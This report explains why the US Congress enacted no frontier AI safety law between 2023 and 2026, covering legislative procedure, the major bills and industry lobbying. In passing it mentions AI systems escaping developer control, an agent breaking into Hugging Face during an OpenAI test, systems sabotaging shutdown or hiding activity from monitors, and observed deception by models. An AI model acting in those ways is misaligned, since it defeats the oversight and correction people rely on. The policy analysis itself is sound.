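# Why the US Congress enacted no frontier AI safety law, 2023 to 2026

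## What would count as a frontier AI safety law, and how a bill passes Congress

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bills often identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, for instance more than 10^26 operations. Since 2023, congressional committees have held hearings on the dangers of frontier models, and members of both parties have introduced bills to regulate their developers. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of those bills. No federal statute written for frontier models requires a company to test a model before release, let outsiders audit it, or report when something goes wrong with it.

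The evidence that Congress has enacted no such law is good but incomplete. The National Archives' *Public Laws* lists 77 laws for the current session, the latest signed on 23 November 2026, and none of their titles mentions AI. Titles alone prove little, since one of the 77 laws is a 567-page spending act. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring dated 18 November, describes every frontier safety measure as a proposal. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The annual defense bill is still pending. Its final text was not yet public on 4 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, and this Congress sits until 3 January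 2027.

### A test for the missing law

A frontier AI safety law is a federal statute that does at least one of two things. It puts binding safety duties on frontier developers, such as testing, outside audits, incident reports or security against theft, or it gives an agency standing power to evaluate a model and, if necessary, order changes or stop it. A statute qualifies if the developer must act and refusing brings a penalty or an order.

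The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill of 2026, would meet both criteria. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, developers would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models for safety, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk." The AI Kill Switch Act would also qualify, because it would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down.

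Much AI legislation fails the test. Funding for AI research, classrooms or teacher training does not count because it does not require developers to do anything.

Defense procurement rules come closer to being a frontier AI safety law. The defense act for fiscal 2026 covers how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The House version for fiscal 2027 contains an AI incident reporting program, but the program concerns systems across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A company that never sold to the Pentagon would have no obligations under the program.

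Chip export controls restrict whom Nvidia and the makers of chip-making equipment may sell to. One can reasonably call them a kind of safety policy, but they don't regulate the conduct of frontier developers. Under them, an American developer with legal chips can train any model it likes. Deepfake laws such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 cover the publication and removal of harmful images, so they regulate content and the platforms that carry it.

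Executive action does not count as a frontier AI safety law, because Congress did not enact it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A harder case arose the same month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, then rescinded the controls a few weeks later, at the end of the month. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The episode suggests that the executive may already have a crude way to shut off access to a model, but Congress had passed no law giving an agency that power for safety purposes.

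### From introduction to signature

Any member can easily introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee with jurisdiction. In the House, the Speaker makes this referral and can send one bill to several committees at once. A 2025 bill on government shutdowns went to Appropriations and four other committees, according to WTFVote's *What Happened in Congress on Friday?* (2025). AI bills are prone to multiple referrals because AI affects so many policy areas. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They split it up, and the frontier safety part became the FRONTIER Act.

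The committee chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing and then a markup, the meeting where members amend it and vote on sending it to the full chamber. If the chair does nothing, the bill usually dies without a vote.

A bill that survives markup still needs time on the floor, and in the House the majority's leaders control the schedule. They have two main ways to bring a bill to a vote. Under a special rule from the Rules Committee, which works closely with the Speaker, a bill needs only a simple majority. Leaders can also bring up less contested bills under "suspension of the rules," which limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting. The ROTOR Act, an aviation safety bill, failed under suspension by 264 to 133 (WTFVote, *What Happened in Congress on Tuesday?*, 2025), one vote short of the 265 it needed. A majority of the House can also use a discharge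 petition to force a bill to the floor against the leaders' wishes. These petitions seldom succeed, though The Independent notes that one brought the Epstein Files Transparency Act to a vote over the Speaker's objections. None of the eleven AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in July 2026 had reached the floor by 17 September.

In the Senate, a bill can pass quickly if no senator objects. If one does, supporters generally need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Forcing them to reach that threshold is called a filibuster, and opponents can use it even against a motion to take up a bill. On 14 July 2026, a motion to end debate on taking up the defense bill failed 50 to 46, ten votes short of the 60 needed. Supporters can reach the threshold, as they did in November, when senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting that also touches data centers.

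Both chambers must then pass the same text. They can appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, but party and committee leaders now mostly negotiate privately and have each chamber vote on the result. The president can sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress overrode none of President Biden's 13 vetoes in 2023 and 2024.

A bill that has not finished this route when a Congress ends is dead. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again at referral. They also have less working time than the two-year term suggests. In 2026 the House had a single working week left in mid-September before it broke until after the November elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That left only the lame-duck session, the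 weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### Must-pass bills, reconciliation and preemption

Sponsors attach much of what Congress enacts to must-pass bills, which Congress cannot easily let lapse. These include spending bills and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, according to TRT World's *US Congress considers 'must-pass' $901bn defence bill that exceeds Trump request*. A senator who would block a standalone measure may let it through if blocking it would hold up the defense bill.

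Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill makes the filibuster easier to overcome, but its inclusion still has to be negotiated, and committee chairs are the harder obstacle. Three chip export bills entered the fiscal 2027 negotiations only after House and Senate leaders had approved them and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on 3 December.

Budget reconciliation is a special procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass bills on spending, taxes and the debt limit without facing a filibuster. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and a duty to test AI models would be an obvious target. In 2025, Republicans used a reconciliation bill to propose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast,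 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The moratorium would not have counted as a safety law even if it had passed, because it put no duty on any developer.

The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also specify which state laws a statute displaces. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which displaces weaker state rules but allows stricter ones. The choice matters because California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from putting "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised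 version that switches to a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also describes this change.

### How often bills become law

Members of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions (which can become law in the same way as bills). That is the sum of the yearly figures in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and its successor for the following year (2026). Of these, 274, or about 1.7 percent, became law, based on the numbering of public laws in the National Archives' *118th Congress*.

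Most bills failed in committee. Excluding joint resolutions, only 8.5 percent emerged from committee in the chamber where they began, and 5.8 percent passed that chamber.

The 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, had enacted 149 laws as of 23 November 2026. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* shows that House bill numbers had reached at least 10,960 by early November and Senate bill numbers at least 5,252, which gives an enactment rate of about 0.9 percent so far. The rate will probably rise, because many laws are enacted at the end of a Congress. Of the 274 laws of the 118th Congress, 115 have higher law numbers than the defense act Biden signed on 23 December 2024.

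Both figures are low by past standards, though most bills failed then too. Gigafact reported in 2020 that an average of 3.6 percent of bills became law in the ten preceding Congresses.

These rates can understate the chance that Congress will legislate on a subject. Many bills are duplicates or symbolic measures that their sponsors never expected to pass, and the text of a bill that fails can still become part of a larger one. Congress also often considers several bills on the same subject. If twenty bills each had an independent 1.7 percent chance, the chance that at least one would pass would be a little under 30 percent, although in practice their chances are linked because they face the same committee chairs and leaders.

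Laws also vary widely in length and substance. Of the 77 on the Archives' list for 2026, 69 run to five pages or fewer, and they include land transfers, a time capsule and a waiver for a posthumous promotion. The longer ones are mostly spending acts, but they also include a 139-page housing act, signed in July, and a 24-page act on sanctions against Russia and Iran. Congress could still pass substantial laws when enough of the people with a veto wanted them.

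Inaction is therefore the default, so the failure of any one AI bill is unsurprising. The question is why frontier AI safety did not become one of the exceptions, despite hearings, sponsors in both parties and growing public alarm. Obstacles that every bill meets are not a sufficient explanation, since the housing act, for example, also faced the filibuster.

### Who held power, and the explanations on offer

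| Period | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118th Congress, January 2023 to January 2025 | Republican | Democratic | Joe Biden, Democrat |
| 119th Congress, January 2025 to January 2027 | Republican | Republican | Donald Trump, Republican (from 20 January 2025) |
| 120th Congress, from January 2027 | Democratic | Democratic | Donald Trump, Republican |

Neither party had 60 senators at any point. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats in the 119th Congress, according to BillTrack50's *United States Stats*, so even under unified control they needed at least seven votes from outside their party to pass an ordinary bill. Democrats will take over in January with 56 senators and at least 259 House members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and to reach two-thirds in each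 chamber if they want to override a Trump veto.

People have offered seven explanations for why Congress enacted no frontier AI safety law. More than one can be true, because once one obstacle stops a bill, any later obstacles may never become visible.

- AI companies and their investors used lobbying and campaign money to block or weaken binding rules.
- The parties disagreed about regulation, and the leaders who control the floor kept the subject off it.
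- Several committees had a claim to AI, and their rivalry slowed or split the bills.
- Members could not agree on whether a federal law should override state AI laws, and safety provisions became hostage to that dispute.
- Biden and Trump both preferred executive action, which left Congress with less reason to legislate or less hope of a signature.
- Lawmakers feared that safety duties would slow American developers and let China overtake them.
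- Voters favored regulation but cared more about other things, so members paid no price for leaving it undone.

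## The bills of 2023 to 2026 and where each stopped

### Licensing and the closed forums of 2023

On 16 May 2023 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked witnesses at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing what AI rules they would write. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license companies like his to develop AI above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licenses. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and outside auditors would check that companies met the standards.

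Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, also favored an agency, and he wanted a review before wide release, which he compared to the one new drugs go through. But Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that existing agencies should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The choice between regulating models and regulating uses matters for anyone drafting a bill, because a rule about uses may put no duty on the company that trained the model.

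In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who was its ranking member, published a one-page framework for regulating models. An independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The body could also audit applicants.

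They did not turn the framework into a bill in that Congress, but they did introduce a bill on one part of it. That bill would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wanted to educate senators before the committees wrote bills. With Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, all closed to the press and the public. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives together with labor and civil rights leaders. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI. One of the last forums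 dealt with catastrophic risk, but none of the nine produced a bill.

### The committee bills of 2024

The four senators published a roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On frontier safety, the senators asked committees to work out under what circumstances the government should require developers to evaluate a model before deployment, but they didn't propose a requirement themselves.

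On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a batch of AI bills, two of which bore on safety. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote one of them, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312). As introduced, it would have required organizations that used AI for certain high-stakes decisions, such as in running critical infrastructure, to assess risks and certify their own compliance with Commerce Department standards. The department would have enforced these duties. The bill sorted systems by use, as Montgomery had suggested, so a company that trained a frontier model and sold it for general purposes would not automatically have faced the heaviest duties.

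Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the second bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178). The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department by executive action, so a later administration could change or close it. The bill would have given the institute a permanent basis in law. The institute would have tested models and written standards, but developers could have declined to take part.

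The House Science Committee approved similar bills in September. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), from Jay Obernolte, would have created a center for voluntary testing and standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. H.R. 9720, from Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, would have had NIST extend its work on software vulnerabilities to AI systems. Neither bill would have required developers to submit models for testing.

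A bipartisan, 24-member House task force then reported on 17 December. Obernolte chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The task force made 89 recommendations and broadly preferred existing regulators and incremental steps to a single comprehensive AI law.

Two days after the report, Mitt Romney, a retiring Utah Republican, introduced the strictest AI bill of that Congress with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment. Developers of the most capable models would have had to guard against the models' use in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The bill would have met the test for a frontier AI safety law, but its sponsors introduced it about two weeks before the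 Congress ended, which left no realistic time for a hearing.

None of these bills reached a floor vote. The lame-duck session was the last chance to attach the committee-approved bills to must-pass legislation, but neither the defense act nor the stopgap spending law of December 2024 included them, and they died when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The safety institute survived, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress had still not authorized it a year later, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Senate committee had approved authorizing it two years before, and the June 2026 House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done so with $100 million a year through fiscal 2029.

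### Mandatory testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing program inside the Energy Department in place of the licensing agency they had proposed earlier. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would cover anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. If Congress did not act, an outdated threshold could stay in place for years.

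Developers would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary whatever he or she requested to run it, which could include source code, training data and model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). No one could deploy a covered system without complying, and releasing an open-source model would count as deployment. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

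The department would offer standardized and classified tests to estimate how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident." These would include attacks by teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. The term "adverse AI incident" covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and deception of a system's own operators. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets," which is much harder to test for in a laboratory.

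Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* correctly describes the bill as making deployment conditional on compliance, but compliance only means taking part and supplying the material. A developer would receive a formal report on the risks the department had found. The bill sets no minimum standard for models to meet, and it would not let the Secretary block a model because it did badly. That would require later legislation. The Secretary would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The program would also develop options, up to and including nationalization, for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

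S. 2938 would still count as a frontier AI safety law, because the testing would be compulsory. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. As of June 2026, LegisLetter, a site that tracks bills, showed no further action. Hawley was still promoting it that September. He said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

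### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Their bill covers what to do after a model goes wrong, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's is mostly about finding out beforehand whether a model might go wrong.

A company is covered only if it offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and if the computing power used to develop the system costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt.

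Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, cut off users, reduce its computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents would include unintended AI conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, as well as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its activity from monitoring tools.

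Orders would have to be proportionate to the danger. Companies would carry them out themselves, since the bill gives the department no direct access to their servers. Officials could then verify compliance through audits and on-site inspections. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

A drafting stamp on the sponsors' copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill appeared two days after the disclosure, and press coverage presented it as a response. The earlier drafting may explain why the bill's shutdown power might not have applied to the breach. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing"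 and applies only to systems that companies offer to third parties, but the breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The revenue test may leave a second gap, because it is based on the previous year's earnings and a new model might have none.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session.

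Two other bills from Lieu and Obernolte deal less directly with frontier models. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), which Obernolte introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report dangers at AI companies. The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), from April 2026, would combine more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers. Neither had received a markup by late November.

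### A ban on superintelligence

The most restrictive bill was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules.

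The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity." Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the ban might cover some models already on sale, depending on how regulators measured the precursors, because researchers have observed deceptive behavior in existing systems.

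Once the pause ended, companies would have to submit their plans to the Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and obtain its approval before public deployment. These requirements are much stricter than those in S. 2938, which requires a developer to take the test but not to pass it. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

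Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

It is slightly unclear how far the bill formally got. Crowell & Moring describe it as introduced in both chambers in September, but Roll Call reported on the day of its unveiling that it had no number yet.

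### The Senate draft and the outlines of late 2026

On 10 September 2026, senators from both parties seemed close to introducing a safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might do so the following week. This appears to be the bill that Thune, by then the majority leader, was negotiating with Klobuchar and with Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee. It built on the accountability bill the committee had approved in 2024, but targeted the developers of the most advanced models instead.

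The draft would have given those developers a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters story, reports that negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), published a few days later, describes a version that would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable". The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

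These accounts come from Senate aides and lobbyists describing unfinished talks, so they are weaker evidence than a published bill. If the final text had kept the duty of care and the power to block releases, it would have been a frontier AI safety law with the majority leader's name on it. The talks had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

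Other proposals were less demanding or less complete. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would direct NIST to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Crowell & Moring also list two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents. Anthropic pitched its own draft to lawmakers in October.

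Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, included one in his July 2026 framework for AI policy. It would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and it would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The other is a House outline that Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, released in November, according to Lau and colleagues. That month, Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write AI bills.

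### How far each proposal got

The table lists sixteen proposals, at least ten of which have bill numbers. Four received a markup, all in 2024, and none of the sixteen received a floor vote. None of the four marked-up bills was written to impose safety duties on frontier developers as such. The bills that clearly would have done so, from Romney's in 2024 to the FRONTIER Act in 2026, do not appear to have received a markup. The count leaves out the eleven AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in July 2026.

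| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main duty or power | Furthest stage reached | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework | Blumenthal, Hawley | Developers of advanced general-purpose models need a license from an independent body | Framework published | September 2023 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Thune, Klobuchar | Organizations using AI for certain high-stakes decisions assess risks and certify compliance | Approved by Senate Commerce | 31 July 2024 |
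| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Cantwell, Young | Permanent AI Safety Institute; voluntary testing | Approved by Senate Commerce | 31 July 2024 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | Obernolte | Center at NIST for voluntary testing and standards | Approved by House Science | September 2024 |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720) | Ross | NIST extends vulnerability tracking to AI | Approved by House Science | September 2024 |
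| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Developers guard against catastrophic misuse; Commerce office reviews models | Introduced | 19 December 2024 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | Obernolte, Lieu | Protection for workers who report dangers | Referred to House Education and Workforce | May 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Developers submit to Energy Department testing before deployment | Referred to Senate Commerce | 29 September 2025 |
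| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Lieu, Obernolte | Package of more than 20 earlier proposals | Introduced | 27 April 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (Senate proposal) | Warner | NIST-led testing; ban on software that bypasses safety controls | Proposed in a policy framework | July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu, Moran | Companies keep the means to shut systems down; Homeland Security can order it | Referred to House Homeland Security | 23 July 2026 |
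| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | Audits, safety assessments and incident reports; Commerce can suspend dangerous work | Introduced | July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | NIST guidelines for controlling AI agents | Announced | 9 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI; federal approval before deployment | Text unveiled; reported as introduced | September 2026 |
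| Senate duty-of-care draft | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; government may block releases | Negotiations stalled | 29 September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (House proposal) | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Outline only | Outline released | November 2026 |

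## Industry lobbying and campaign money

Many advocacy groups think the bills stalled because AI companies paid to stop them. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) argue that a surge of mostly corporate lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." In remarks published by Sludge (2026), Tanglis warned of a future in which "corporate executives and their hired lobbyists will decide how to implement safety protocols."

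Other critics are blunter. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, wrote that the industry's "only path to winning is to buy the referees." The group's executive director, Sacha Haworth, told WIRED that an industry super PAC had tried to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out on AI safety" (quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, complained of "letting billionaire AI CEOs write their own rules" (quoted in Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

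Some members of Congress talk in similar terms. After the midterms, Greg Casar, the House sponsor of the superintelligence ban, said the new Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that technology executives would have to plant new forests to make the paper for all the subpoenas.

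The case that lobbying mattered is strongest when it is fairly modest. Companies would only have had to persuade a committee chair to postpone a markup, or a party leader to spend floor time on something else, rather than turn a majority of Congress against a bill. They also had a lot at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have sought valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Delaying a rule that threatened even a small part of that value would be worth far more to them than the few million dollars a year they might spend on lobbying.

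### How companies influence Congress

Direct lobbying is the most visible channel. Lobbyists meet members and their staff, comment on drafts and supply information. In the second quarter of 2026, six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the role of money in politics, told Fortune (2026) that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives."

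Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said AI companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win an industrial policy that supports them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

Trade associations let companies push a shared position without each having to defend it in public. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the US Chamber of Commerce had 91 people lobbying on AI in 2025, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. Associations also produce research, such as an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it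 is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster AI adoption.

Companies also help draft bills. Congressional offices have few people who understand how developers train or test frontier models, so a lobbyist who supplies usable text can save them weeks of work. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, a 2006 article by the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists rarely change legislators' minds and mostly provide this kind of help, giving legislators who already agree with them the information and labor to do more. If that is right, companies could influence which bills advance without changing any votes.

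Some lobbyists used to work in Congress. Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Representative Garret Graves co-chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. Ryan McConaghy, once a senior adviser to Chuck Schumer, is a partner at Forbes Tate Partners. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* lists the firm among the 20 that earned the most from AI lobbying in 2025. Former members and staff know who decides whether a bill moves and can usually reach those people directly.

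The last channel is election spending, which can deter politicians who aren't its target. If a super PAC spends millions of dollars against one candidate who wrote an AI law, other politicians may decide that the subject isn't worth the risk, even if the group never spends anything against them.

### What the companies spent

The number of organizations reporting AI lobbying tripled in 2023 and had reached 774 by 2025, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics (Truthout, *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*). The Financial Times counted more than 500 in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier and almost double the number in 2023 (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, 2025). More than 100 clients hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026 (Oprysko, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, 2026).

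Tanglis and O'Grady instead counted individual lobbyists whose disclosures mentioned AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. They found 1,332 in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 26 percent of all federal lobbyists.

Most of these lobbyists were not working against safety bills. They included lobbyists for hospitals, defense contractors, banks and film studios, and software companies accounted for less than a third of the corporate total. Some clients were adversaries of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers and paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Still, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist-client relationships that Tanglis and O'Grady identified.

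The amount spent on AI lobbying is harder to measure. Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million paid to lobbying firms in 2025 by clients that listed AI among their issues, but many of those clients also paid for work on other subjects. The count leaves out what companies spent on their own lobbying staff.

The company totals below cover lobbying on every subject, which for Meta includes children's safety and chip exports as well as AI. The 2025 totals come mostly from Issue One's count, as reported by Raw Story and in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The earliest figures for Meta, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and those for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from The American Bazaar. The 2026 figures are sums of quarterly amounts from Issue One, the Tech Oversight Project,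 Infobae and, for Meta's third quarter, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.1 million in the third quarter | — | $26.3 million | $19.0 million to September |
| Alphabet (Google) | $3.0 million in the third quarter | about $14.8 million | $16.6 million | $9.4 million to June |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million in the third quarter | about $10.3 million | $10.1 million | $5.6 million to June |
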